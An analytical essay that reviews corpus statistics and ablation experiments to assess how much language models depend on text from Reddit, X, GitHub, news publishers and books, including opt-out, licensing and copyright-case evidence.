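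### How much comes from large platforms

Each platform's share of a broad crawl can be tiny. Elazar and colleagues found that the most common domain in C4, the New York Times's, supplied less than 0.05% of the pages, so no Reddit, Wikipedia, GitHub or Stack Exchange domain can have supplied more. Some crawls are less even, such as mC4-en, where google.com accounted for over 5% of documents.

Platform text has a larger share where developers add it deliberately. The Stack, another of the ten corpora, consists entirely of GitHub code and has 1.5 trillion tokens. GitHub code made up 7% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Everything in that mix except web pages, academic PDFs and GitHub code came to only about 3%, including any separate collection of Wikipedia or Stack Exchange pages. Reddit made up 11.9% of the research mix based on Dolma. The GitHub and Reddit shares reflect what the developers chose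 to include, so they are weak evidence of how much worse a model would be without either platform.

Reddit has also influenced the choice of pages from other sites for corpora besides Olmo 3's. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, an early language model, from web pages that ranked highly on Reddit. The filter for DCLM, an open corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens, learned partly from high-scoring posts on the forum r/ExplainLikeImFive, according to *SmolLM2* (2025). But a filter like this can learn from old posts already in circulation, so it gives Reddit little power over a developer today.

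### How much text exists

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the total amount of text that people have written online. For the public web, they multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page. For platforms, they combined numbers of users or posts with average lengths. Their revised estimates, from 2024, are:

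| Text | Estimated tokens |
|---|---:|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion |
| All web pages in Google's index | 510 trillion |
| Facebook | 100 trillion |
| Twitter (now X) | 17 trillion |
| Instagram | 8 trillion |
| Reddit | 0.6 trillion |
| Messages in Meta's apps | over 1,000 trillion |

The platform figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and Reddit's looks especially doubtful. Villalobos and colleagues assume 60,000 posts a day averaging 48 tokens and 500,000 comments averaging 21, which comes to about five billion tokens a year, but they report 75 billion. Even at the higher figure, Reddit's whole archive would be less than 0.5% of the size of Common Crawl.

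They do not separately estimate the number of tokens in YouTube's transcripts, but their assumptions give an upper limit. Users upload about a trillion seconds of video a year, and a second of speech contains at most five tokens. That would be about five trillion tokens a year if somebody were talking in every second of every video.

Facebook and the messaging apps have far more text than Reddit, but the amount of text is a poor measure of its usefulness for training. The average tweet has an estimated seven tokens, and the average message has fewer. Villalobos and colleagues expect social media text to be substantially lower in quality than web pages. They also point out that training on private messages would seriously violate privacy, and that no single developer is likely to get data from all the competing companies that hold it.

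A more useful figure is the amount of public text good enough for training, adjusted for the benefit of training on the same text several times. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated this "effective stock" at around 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The central estimate is about 20 times the number of tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.

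If past trends continued, developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, which supports the argument that closed archives will become more valuable as substitutes run out. But Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding all the text on closed platforms and in messaging apps would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because training sets have been growing so fast. If they are right, no single platform can do much to relieve a general shortage of text.

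Paying people to write replacements would not solve a general shortage either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. At the same rate, commissioning as many words as Reddit's archive contains would cost a few billion dollars. Most developers could not afford that many words, but a developer that needed text on only a few subjects could commission a small fraction of that amount.

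### Facts found on only a few sites

Totals like these are least helpful for rare facts. A model can learn much the same from other sites if its developer loses a billion tokens of opinions about popular films. But if the developer loses the only site that lists a village chess club's results, the model cannot learn them, however much other text it has. Jia and Nagaraj's results for obscure books are consistent with this.

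*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how often this might matter. It is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Most of the original questions are about obscure matters, such as how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, a college team, in the 2017–18 season. Each came with at least two web addresses supporting the answer, supplied by different people.

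After removing similar questions, Haas and colleagues had 2,664 left. They then dropped those whose supporting pages belonged to publishers that use Google's, OpenAI's or Anthropic's controls over how AI uses the publishers' pages. Publishers usually set these controls in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. This left 1,855 questions, 30% fewer. Haas and colleagues explained that the answers to such niche questions might be on very few websites.

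For nearly a third of these questions, people looking for evidence had found it on a site that restricts AI companies. This suggests that opt-outs could affect rare facts much more than the small size of most sites would imply. However, Haas and colleagues do not report searching for the same facts on other sites, or training a model without data from the restricted sites. The questions are also not a random sample of rare facts. For example, the original set included 119 about when various Colombian municipalities were founded.

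Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4% before this step and 55.0% after it. Treating the score as a simple average, which is only roughly correct, implies that it scored about 53% on the dropped questions. This suggests that the model did almost as well on facts from restricted sites as on the rest.

There are at least three possible explanations: other sites may have had the same facts, Google may have collected the pages before the publishers restricted them, or some of the publishers may have restricted only OpenAI or Anthropic. Which explanation is right matters for competition, because a new developer that respects the controls could count on getting the facts only if unrestricted sites also had them.

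A developer can sometimes avoid the problem through retrieval, fetching documents when a user asks a question instead of learning from them in training. SimpleQA Verified tests models without search, so it does not measure how much retrieval would help. Retrieval would not always be possible, since Google's control, for example, lets publishers refuse both training and the use of their pages to support answers in its Gemini apps.

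The benchmark also provides little evidence about forums. Each question has one short answer that can be checked against a published source, often an encyclopedia. The benchmark does not test knowledge such as which of three repairs will stop a particular dishwasher from leaking, which is the kind most likely to be found only in an old forum thread.

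## Experiments that leave out news, books and opted-out sites

Comparing corpora can show that a text has no copies, but only an ablation can show whether a model trained without it performs worse. Researchers have run several ablations on text whose owners object to AI training: websites that have opted out, newspapers and books. None of these experiments removed data from a large social platform, but they test publishers' claim that models need their text and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere, which is much the same claim that platforms make.

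### Sites that opt out

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measured the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained on a whole corpus and an otherwise identical model trained only on the part of it from sites that permit AI crawlers.

Fan and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages taken from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt file at the time of each visit, but many sites have tightened their files since mid-2023, and their older pages are still in the archive. So they removed every document from sites that, as of January 2025, blocked the AI crawlers on a list that included OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's. This removed 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most documents were mainly about news, science and technology, and health.

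The team then trained a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version of the corpus. Because the token count was the same, other pages replaced those from the opted-out sites in the second model's training data. Across ten standard benchmarks, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5 and the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8. Fan and colleagues then also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which cut the corpus by about another 4%. A third model, trained on what was left, averaged 42.6.

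The individual scores are less reassuring than the averages. The second model's lead came from Winogrande, a test with two possible answers to each question, where it scored 57.5, the model with all the data scored 52.2, and guessing would score about 50. On the other nine tests, the model with all the data was slightly ahead, by 41.4 to 41.1. On CommonsenseQA, which has five possible answers to each question, all three models scored between 20 and 21, about the same as guessing. Removing a source can't push a score much below chance, so these tests could have detected a large loss of general ability but not a small one.

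Narrower tests did find losses. On Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual claims into categories, the model trained without opted-out sites was noticeably worse at facts from tables, lists and databases, and at spotting false claims written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that science and medical sites contain a lot of tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist falsehoods.

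### Copies of the news

Removing the news made so little difference partly because other sites had republished it. Fan and colleagues counted the documents that shared a run of 50 words with pages from three opted-out sites, before and after removing the sites that opted out:

| Source of the matching passage | Share of documents in the full corpus | Share after removing opted-out sites |
|---|---:|---:|
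| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

The share of documents that matched a New York Times article fell by only a quarter. Examples the team found among the remaining matches included a personal blog that reposted a whole article and a news site that quoted a long passage from another article. Medical Xpress, a health news site, itself republishes other organisations' material. Its matches included a Stanford press release and an Associated Press report on the first coronavirus cases in Wuhan, both of which other sites had also carried.

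Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, differs from news in that other sites had mostly not republished its users' own posts. The matches that the team inspected were passages that users had quoted from elsewhere, such as a few lines of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A developer that lost Stack Exchange would still have those passages from other sources, but would lose most of the answers that users wrote themselves. The result for news is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a forum disappeared.

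Even the model trained without data from any of the 1,158 news publishers did no worse on questions about facts that had changed over time or about political claims. Fan and colleagues attribute this to republished articles and other sites that reported the same facts.

The researchers also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on New York Times articles. The model with all the data answered 28.9% correctly, the model without opted-out sites 27.5%, and the model without any of the news publishers 27.3%. With four options per question, guessing would give 25%, and the 14-question difference between the first two models could easily be chance. Adding more permitted text helped at least as much as including the articles. A model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens without opted-out sites scored 30.2%, and a version with the opted-out news sites restored for the last 100 billion tokens scored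 30.1%.

### The case of medicine

To test particular subjects, Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without one group of opted-out sites. Adding news sites did not improve the score on questions based on Reuters articles, which went from 65.1 to 64.6. Adding mathematics and science sites left the score on a science test at 90.0.

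Adding medical sites, including WebMD, Healthline and the JAMA Network's medical journals, did seem to help. The score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a set of claims about public health and science rose from 44.5 to 46.9. However, in a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens in all, the PubMedQA score fell slightly and the other rose by only 0.6 points.

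Medical data may have stood out because there was more of it. The medical sites contained about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1.4 billion for mathematics and science and one billion for news. The team mixed in each group at its natural share of a 4.5-trillion-token corpus. The last 100 billion tokens included roughly 220 million medical tokens and about 22 million news tokens, so the experiment was very unlikely to detect any effect from news.

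A two-point gain from a fifth of a percent of the text would be impressive, but some of it may be noise. Adding the mathematics and science sites also raised the score on the health and science claims by 1.1 points, which Fan and colleagues treat as random variation. Medical publishers still look like the owners in this study most likely to have text that is hard to replace. A developer that cared about medicine could also give their text a much larger share of the training data than it would naturally have, as the Olmo team does with small, valuable sources in midtraining.

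### Norwegian books and newspapers

English has so much open text that almost any single source is a small part of it. Norwegian has far less, so publishers' text might matter more. In late 2023, Norwegian rights-holders complained to their government about the use of their work in AI training. The culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how much difference such work makes, to help it design a scheme for paying authors. The library was well placed because it has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers.

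In the resulting study, called Mímir, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained 17 models with seven billion parameters each. Their *base* corpus had 40.1 billion words of web pages, code, government reports, and books and newspapers that they could use freely. Their *extended* corpus had 82.1 billion words, including 27 billion from books and newspapers that publishers control. They trained one model from scratch on each corpus. They also took the base model and continued its training on various parts of the publishers' text. The total score adds up results for nine skills, based on 28 tasks:

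| Training data | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base | 413.98 | |
| Extended | 441.83 | +6.73% |
| Base, then nonfiction books and newspapers | 440.97 | +6.52% |
| Base, then newspapers | 440.35 | +6.37% |
| Base, then all books | 427.30 | +3.22% |
| Base, then translated books | 409.54 | −1.07% |
| Base, then fiction | 408.20 | −1.40% |

The extended corpus was better, but it was also twice as large. Publishers supplied about two thirds of its extra 42 billion words. The other 15 billion were mostly web text, code and Wikipedia articles, which de la Rosa and colleagues added to keep each language's share of the corpus the same. The 6.73% therefore does not fully separate the effect of quality from the effect of quantity.

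The difference in corpus size matters less because both models trained for the same number of steps. The base model went through its corpus about three times and the extended model about twice, so the extended model trained on more varied text but the same total amount. Earlier research that the team cites found that repetition keeps helping well beyond three passes. But measuring how much of the gain came from the publishers would require a third corpus, in which all 42 billion extra words were ordinary web text.

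The models that continued from base trained for 10,000 extra steps, or about 16% longer, and the study had no control model that spent those steps on more base text. Some of the gain from newspapers could therefore come from the extra training. Comparing these models with one another is fairer, since they all got the same number of extra steps. In that comparison, newspapers were clearly more useful than fiction, although the fiction collection was also smaller, so the model repeated it more often.

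The gain from newspapers came mostly from a few skills. The score for Norwegian language, which covers grammar, idioms and comma placement, rose from 38.3 to 58.2. Translation rose from 41.6 to 52.9, and recognising whether a review is positive or negative rose from 69.5 to 76.6. World knowledge barely changed, and reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning, summarisation, and fairness and truthfulness all got worse. The model therefore mostly learned to write correct Norwegian from the newspapers. It could probably learn that from any large collection of carefully edited Norwegian, so a developer could replace one newspaper with another, but perhaps not all of them at once.

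The gain nearly disappeared when the team started from an existing model. They took Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral had trained mostly on English, and trained it further on each Norwegian corpus. It scored 480.28 with the base corpus and 482.98 with the extended one, a difference of 0.6%. De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. Mistral 7B may already have been trained on so much text that more added little, which would mean that publishers' text has good substitutes. Or its undisclosed training data may already have included text similar to the publishers', in which case the result would not show that publishers' text has good substitutes.

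A developer in Norway could get a much better model by starting from Mistral 7B, which anyone can download, than by training one from scratch on nearly every Norwegian book and newspaper. Mistral 7B scored 448.01 even before any of this Norwegian training, though it was poor at Norwegian grammar and summarising.

A very small set of training examples also partly substituted for the books. Research assistants wrote or annotated nearly 5,000 examples of instructions with good responses, and the team trained the models further on them. This raised the base model's score to 445.39, slightly above that of the extended model without such training. The extended model also improved, to 458.36, but its lead over the base model fell from 6.7% to 2.9%. The examples replaced much of the books' effect on the score but not the books' content, since they probably helped mostly by showing the models how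 to carry out tasks like translation.

De la Rosa and colleagues had planned to release the base corpus and the models trained on it, but after seeing the results, some rights-holders wanted to reinterpret the agreements that had let the team use their newspapers. The team removed the affected newspapers, about a billion words, and trained new models, which performed about as well.

### Meta's tests with pirated books

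AI companies run many ablations but rarely publish them. Business Insider's *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025) cites a Meta engineer who mentioned more than 100 ablations run during work on Llama 4 and earlier models. Nick Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, told the site that publishing the results would give owners of text a stronger case for asking for payment.

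Some of Meta's results became public in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright lawsuit by thirteen authors. Meta had replaced part of the training data for a Llama model with books from LibGen, a large library of pirated books and papers. The model's performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, improved by 4.5% with a mix of science, technology and fiction books, and by 6% with fiction alone. Its performance on SIQA, a test about social situations, improved by up to 5.5%.

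Business Insider illustrates what the books might have taught the model with a BoolQ question about whether elves and humans can have children in *The Lord of the Rings*. Vincent thinks a model can only be sure of the answer if it has trained on Tolkien's books. But BoolQ normally supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question, and the model has to work out the answer from that. The books may therefore have made Llama better at following long stretches of prose, which would help with questions on any subject. If so, many other books could teach the same skill.

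Meta did not always find that books helped. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes an internal Meta message about an evaluation of copyrighted works such as LibGen fiction. The message says that "the upside from using these is negligible" and that the legal limitations are significant. Meta decided against using that collection, but changed its mind in spring 2023 and trained on LibGen. The message does not necessarily contradict the gains on BoolQ, since results can differ with the model, the rest of the data and the benchmark. But it is a reason not to treat 6% as the value of fiction in general.

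The lawyers also describe how Meta decided which books to license. A Meta engineer compared one publisher's catalogue with LibGen, found about 90% of it there, and concluded that Meta did not need the deal. In 2024 Meta planned to approach only the publishers with the most books missing from its collection. Meta was judging each catalogue by its marginal value over the books it already had, which were pirated. A competitor that refused to use pirated books would have had to value the same catalogue closer to its full worth.

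### What one book is worth

An expert witness for Meta, by contrast, said that adding a single book to pretraining changed a model's scores on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which was no different from noise. Vincent discussed this figure in a short post in April 2025, alongside the reports of Meta's gains from whole collections of books.

A single book can have no visible effect even when the whole collection is valuable. If 10,000 books together raise a score by 6%, the average contribution is 0.0006% per book, a hundredth of the expert's limit. Finding no visible effect from one book therefore doesn't show whether the collection is valuable. A leave-one-out test like this also gives a book no credit for anything the model could also learn from other books.

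Noise makes such a small effect almost impossible to measure. On a test the size of BoolQ, 0.06% is about ten questions. If a model has a 75% chance of getting each question right, its score on a new set of questions of that size would typically vary by about 55 questions either way. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this variation, but training adds more, because two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models. Vincent notes that the AI researcher Lucas Beyer raised this objection to the 0.06% figure.

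Suppose scores vary by half a percentage point from one training run to the next. To measure an effect of 0.06 points with a 95% margin of error of 0.03, a developer would have to train about 2,100 models with the book and 2,100 without it. An effect of five points would be clear after one run of each. Developers can therefore use ablations to decide whether to train on a library, but not whether to train on a particular novel. The effect of one book is easier to see in questions about that book, as Jia and Nagaraj found by asking models to fill in names blanked out of pirated books.

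Vincent argues that the right size of group to test depends on who can bargain together. The value of one book is relevant only if every author negotiates alone, and the value of all human writing would be relevant only if everyone negotiated together. Vincent prefers to measure the value of data from whole firms, groups of firms or economic sectors. The choice is simple for platforms. One Reddit user's comments are worth almost nothing to a developer, but Reddit sells all users' comments together, so the relevant ablation leaves out the whole archive.

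The judge in the case ruled for Meta in 2025. According to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the decision, the judge accepted that language models work better when they train on more high-quality material. This helped Meta because it meant copying whole books was reasonably necessary for its purpose. The finding was about high-quality material in general, and the judge did not have to decide whether other text could have replaced the plaintiffs' books.

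### Models trained only on permitted text

Another approach is to train a complete model only on permitted text and compare it with models whose developers were less selective. The comparison is less exact than an ablation because the models differ in many other ways, but researchers can make it with much larger models.

Apertus is a family of open models that Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its developers, who include several of Fan's colleagues, applied opt-outs from January 2025 to older crawls as well as new ones, and trained the models on about 15 trillion tokens. On six tests of general language understanding, the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 67.5, against 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size. The smaller model, with eight billion, averaged 65.8, against 65.4 for its Llama counterpart.

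But these tests are not very demanding. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model scored only two points higher than its eight-billion-parameter one, so models that tie on them could still differ greatly in ability. On harder tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, the larger Apertus model trailed the Llama model of its size. Opt-outs may not be the reason, since a large share of Apertus's training was in languages other than English.

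For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text that was in the public domain or under an open licence, a stricter rule than using every site that had not objected. They trained Comma, a seven-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens of it. Comma averaged 54.7 across eleven benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for the first Llama model of that size, which trained on about as many tokens without the licensing restriction.

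Comma scored higher than Llama on HumanEval, a set of programming problems (36.5 against 19.9). But it scored lower on HellaSwag (62.6 against 76.2), where a model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a description of an everyday activity. This pattern is not surprising, because openly licensed text includes a lot of code and research papers but few blogs and little about hobbies or household advice. It suggests that ordinary people's writing about daily life is harder to replace than formal text, at least for a developer limited to open licences.

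Comma does not show that developers can do without platforms, because the Common Pile includes openly licensed posts from Stack Exchange, code from GitHub and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Fan and colleagues removed Stack Exchange because its robots.txt file disallowed crawlers, even though its users' posts carry an open licence. Whether a developer may use the same forum answer can therefore depend on whether it checks robots.txt or the licence. Where users have chosen an open licence, the platform has much less power to stop others from using copies already in circulation.

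### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, and small models retain much less of their training data. Fan and colleagues gave their New York Times questions to two large models without showing them the articles. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered 91.7% correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 89.8%. DeepSeek-R1 had generated the questions, which may have helped it, but the best of the team's own 1.5-billion-parameter models scored only 30.2%. Removing the Times from the training data cannot do much harm to a model that learned almost nothing from it. Frontier models retain more, so the gap for rare facts could be larger than these experiments found.

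The gap could also be smaller for frontier developers, because they have much more text of other kinds. The main runs in Fan and colleagues' study used 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Meta used for Llama 3, and the Norwegian results suggest that publishers' text adds little to a model already trained on a great deal of other text. The larger gap seems more likely for facts that appear on few sites, and the smaller one for grammar, reasoning and other general skills. Frontier developers could test this with their own ablations, but they keep the results private.

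The choice of tests matters as much as the size of the model. In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to recognise the right answer, whereas users mostly ask it to write something. Fan and colleagues' science test mainly required recall, and they consider their models too small to test scientific reasoning reliably. In the Norwegian study, the model trained further on fiction had the lowest total score but produced the most varied writing. De la Rosa and colleagues want new benchmarks for creative writing and for understanding plots, because the existing ones may miss what fiction contributes. Existing tests could also miss the value of forum posts, which may lie in practical advice that exam questions do not cover.

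These experiments removed old text from archives after other sites had already had years to copy it. Developers will be able to collect copies of news published after a block only if other sites keep reposting it and keep admitting crawlers. Fan and colleagues do not know whether the gap will widen as more owners opt out. Their permitted text still included blogs that had reposted articles from the Times, and a developer that respects opt-outs would lose those copies too if the blogs blocked its crawler.

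## Experiments with forum posts, social media and code

News articles were easy to replace partly because other sites had copied them. Other sites copy forum answers much less, so forum text should be harder to replace, provided a model learns something from it that it doesn't learn from other text. The case for platform text is that it is conversational, it records first-hand experience, users vote for the best of it, and more of it appears every day.

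Researchers have run experiments that bear on dialogue, votes and freshness, mostly with small models. The effect of first-hand experience is much harder to isolate. An experiment would need two sets of posts that differed only in whether the writers had done what they described, such as repairing a dishwasher, and nobody appears to have tried this. The closest evidence is indirect, such as Comma's low score on everyday activities after training on openly licensed text.

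### Taking sources out of the Pile

The Pile is an open corpus from 2020 that combines 22 sources. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, sorted these into nine groups. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the whole corpus and nine more that each lacked one group. All ten trained for the same number of steps, so other text took the place of whatever was missing. After some extra training on how to answer questions, each model took 27 sets of questions. The last column shows the change in the average score compared with the model trained on everything:

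| Text removed | Share of the Pile | Change in score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common Crawl pages | 27% | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| Pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts | 7% | −1.4 |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −1.2 |
| Court filings and patents | 9% | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| GitHub, Stack Exchange and maths problems | 19% | −0.1 |
| Other academic papers | 13% | +0.2 |
| Chat logs, emails, subtitles and Hacker News | 1% | +0.4 |

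The last group is the most conversational, and the model did slightly better without it. But the group contains nothing from Reddit or X, and YouTube subtitles are only one part of it. It also made up just 1% of the corpus, so removing it was unlikely to have a visible effect.

Removing GitHub and Stack Exchange made almost no difference either, although their group made up a fifth of the corpus. The questions required no programming, so this result shows only that code and technical answers add little to general question answering. It also doesn't show what Stack Exchange contributes by itself, because the two sources were removed together.

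Small differences in this table may be noise, because Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. On questions drawn from the web, all nine models scored at least 2.5 lower than the model trained on everything, including the one that had lost only court filings and patents. Patents seem unlikely to help with such questions. It is more likely that the model trained on everything happened to do well on them, which would make every removal look harmful.

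### Reddit threads

The Allen Institute tested Reddit data more directly while building Dolma, its three-trillion-token corpus. The Reddit part draws on 378 million posts and comments from December 2005 to March 2023 (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024). After filtering, it makes up about 3% of the corpus.

Anyone can reply to any comment in a Reddit thread, so threads branch, and a developer has to decide how to turn them into plain text. Soldaini and colleagues tried treating each post or comment as a separate document, joining comments from the same thread into a dialogue, and putting the whole thread into one document, with indentation to show who was replying to whom. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on each version, and keeping posts and comments separate worked best.

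If models mainly learned dialogue from Reddit, we would expect cutting up the conversations to hurt performance. However, the tests were multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about science, common sense and short passages, and none involved holding a conversation. Soldaini and colleagues suspect that the artificial formatting, or the many short and repetitive comments in full threads, made the longer documents worse. Presenting threads more cleanly might change the result.

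Developers have trained models on very different proportions of conversation. Longpre and colleagues list forums, social media and other conversations as half of the training data for PaLM, a Google model from 2022, but only 2% for Meta's first Llama model a year later.

None of this shows what happens to a model that never trains on Reddit. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models that could help answer that question. Their 25 training sets include a later version of Dolma in full, the same corpus without Reddit, and the same corpus without code. They trained models of 14 sizes on each set. The largest size has one billion parameters, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens three times, with different random starting points. All the models are public, so anyone can test them on subjects where Reddit might matter.

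Even this design could easily miss a small effect. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores from otherwise identical runs could have a standard deviation of up to two percentage points on most tasks. With that much variation and three runs on each side, a difference of less than about three points on a single task could easily be due to chance. A source that supplies a few percent of the text would have to be remarkably good to change a score that much. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise, but it also hides a gain in one narrow subject.

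Reddit text may do more in midtraining, where developers use less data and choose it more carefully. Ettinger and colleagues made 370 million flashcards from Reddit text for Olmo 3, averaging about 58 tokens each, and used just over a quarter of them. The team tests candidate data before including it, so the flashcards probably helped, but their inclusion does not show by how much. Flashcards keep what people in a thread were discussing but drop the back-and-forth, so another forum that covered the same subjects could provide material for similar ones.

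### Votes as quality labels

Reddit's best-known contribution to language models was as a filter for pages on other sites. OpenAI considered Common Crawl too noisy, so it used Reddit's rankings to choose web pages for GPT-2's training data. OpenAI benefited from the work Reddit's users had done to find these pages, without paying anyone to rate them.

The Pile includes a collection built in the same way, and the experiment by Longpre and colleagues gives a rough idea of its value. Removing these pages lowered the score by 1.4, or about 0.2 for each percent of the corpus. Removing the Common Crawl pages lowered it by 4.8, or about 0.18 for each percent. So the pages that Reddit users chose contributed about as much to the score, for their quantity, as filtered pages from an ordinary crawl. This comparison may slightly understate the value of the Reddit pages, since removing a quarter of a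 corpus should do more harm per page than removing a small part. Still, it gives no sign that Reddit users' votes identified text that other filters could not.

Dolma also used votes to choose among Reddit's own comments, dropping those with a score below three. Soldaini and colleagues cite research suggesting that low-scoring comments tend to be buried deep in a thread or to provoke angry arguments. On GitHub, users give stars to projects they like, which are similar to votes. Soldaini and colleagues found that a model did better when they added a set of rules that, among other things, discarded projects with few or no stars. But they tested the rules together, so the gain may have come from other rules, such as the one against files with too few or too many code comments.

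Votes are useful as labels only if people vote for the qualities that help a model learn, and on X people may vote for qualities that hinder learning.

### Popular posts on X

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trivial but engaging posts make a model worse. The researchers started with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and selected "junk" in two ways. In the first, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined, while comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled each post by its content, either as junk, such as clickbait or conspiracy theories, or as high quality. Its labels agreed with those of human raters 76% of the time.

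Each set had 1.22 million tokens. Xing and colleagues continued the training of four finished models on these sets, then gave every model the same 5,000 examples of how to follow instructions. The most detailed results are for Llama 3 8B. The reasoning test consists of school science questions that the model works through step by step, and the other test requires finding and combining information in a long text:

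| Extra training text | Reasoning | Long texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |
| Posts rated high quality | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| Posts rated junk | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Short, popular posts harmed the models most. Length explains part of this, but popularity had a separate effect. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the model trained on popular posts scored 16.6 points lower on reasoning than the one trained on ignored posts. Selecting by length alone produced a gap of 10.0 points. For long texts, length mattered slightly more than popularity. A developer that used engagement on X as a sign of quality would therefore choose some of the worst text for these purposes.

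The high-quality posts are more relevant to whether X's archive is valuable, and they barely changed either score. An owner of X who filtered the posts carefully could avoid the damage but would gain nothing on these tests.

Popular posts would probably do much less harm in pretraining than the headline result suggests, because developers would mix X posts with trillions of tokens of other text. When junk made up 20% of the engagement-based mix and long, ignored posts made up the rest, the model scored 71.2 on reasoning, compared with 72.1 with no junk, and did equally well on long texts.

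The experiment also gave further training to models that were already finished. Llama 3's original training set was about 12 million times as large as each set of posts, so the model is unlikely to have lost its knowledge of school science after so little extra text. A simpler explanation is that it learned to answer briefly. After training on short, popular posts, the model gave no reasoning before its answer in 84% of the questions it got wrong. After six rounds in which GPT-4o-mini pointed out what was missing and the model tried again, it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model.

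Xing and colleagues argue that the damage is more than a change in style. When they repeated the instruction training with ten times as many examples, the model still scored 17.3 points below the original on reasoning. They also report that short texts and a limited vocabulary cannot fully explain the decline. But the instruction examples were general, and examples of careful step-by-step reasoning might have repaired more of the damage. The study is stronger evidence about how to select posts than about whether a model benefits from having X in its pretraining data.

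### Fresh posts

None of those tests asked about current events, which is where X's owner would expect its posts to help most. A different experiment by Longpre and colleagues comes closer to testing freshness. They built versions of a web corpus from crawls made in different years and trained a model on each. They then trained each model further on tweets labelled with the writer's political affiliation, and tested whether it could work out the affiliation of people who tweeted in 2021. These are the percentages it got right:

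| Years of the labelled tweets | Web text from 2013 | Web text from 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2009–2013 | 67.2 | 69.0 |
| 2018–2019 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| 2020–2021 | 91.9 | 93.8 |

Replacing the oldest labelled tweets with the newest raised the score by about 25 points, while nine years' worth of newer web text raised it by only two or three. People's political vocabulary changes quickly, and web pages from 2022 were a poor substitute for tweets from the right period.

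Of these experiments, this one gives the strongest evidence that a platform has something other text cannot replace, although the task was to interpret the platform's own posts. A company would need recent posts from X to track opinion there, but it could use any news site to teach a model who won an election. The experiment also suggests that a small amount of fresh text can be enough, since the labelled tweets came in a short final stage of training, after the model had learned most of what it knew from the web. An owner selling such posts would have a valuable product for some buyers but no control over who can build a capable general model.

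### Code from GitHub

Code has the clearest benefits of any platform text, some of them outside programming. Soldaini and colleagues trained three models with about a billion parameters on a web corpus in which code from GitHub made up 0%, 5% or 15% of the text. They tested them on bAbI, a set of simple puzzles that involve keeping track of people and objects in a story, and on WebNLG, where a model turns structured facts into sentences. They also used the school maths problems in GSM8K, and let the models solve these by writing short Python programs:

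| Test | No code | 5% code | 15% code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| bAbI | 0.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| WebNLG | 16.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| GSM8K with Python | 11.8 | 14.2 | 14.7 |

On two of the three tests, making code 5% of the training data provided most of the gain. These models trained on up to 150 billion tokens, so 5% was at most 7.5 billion tokens, less than 2% of the GitHub code in Dolma. A developer that wants these general benefits therefore needs some code, but far less than all of GitHub. A larger model that has to write complicated software would need much more, though these tests do not show how much.

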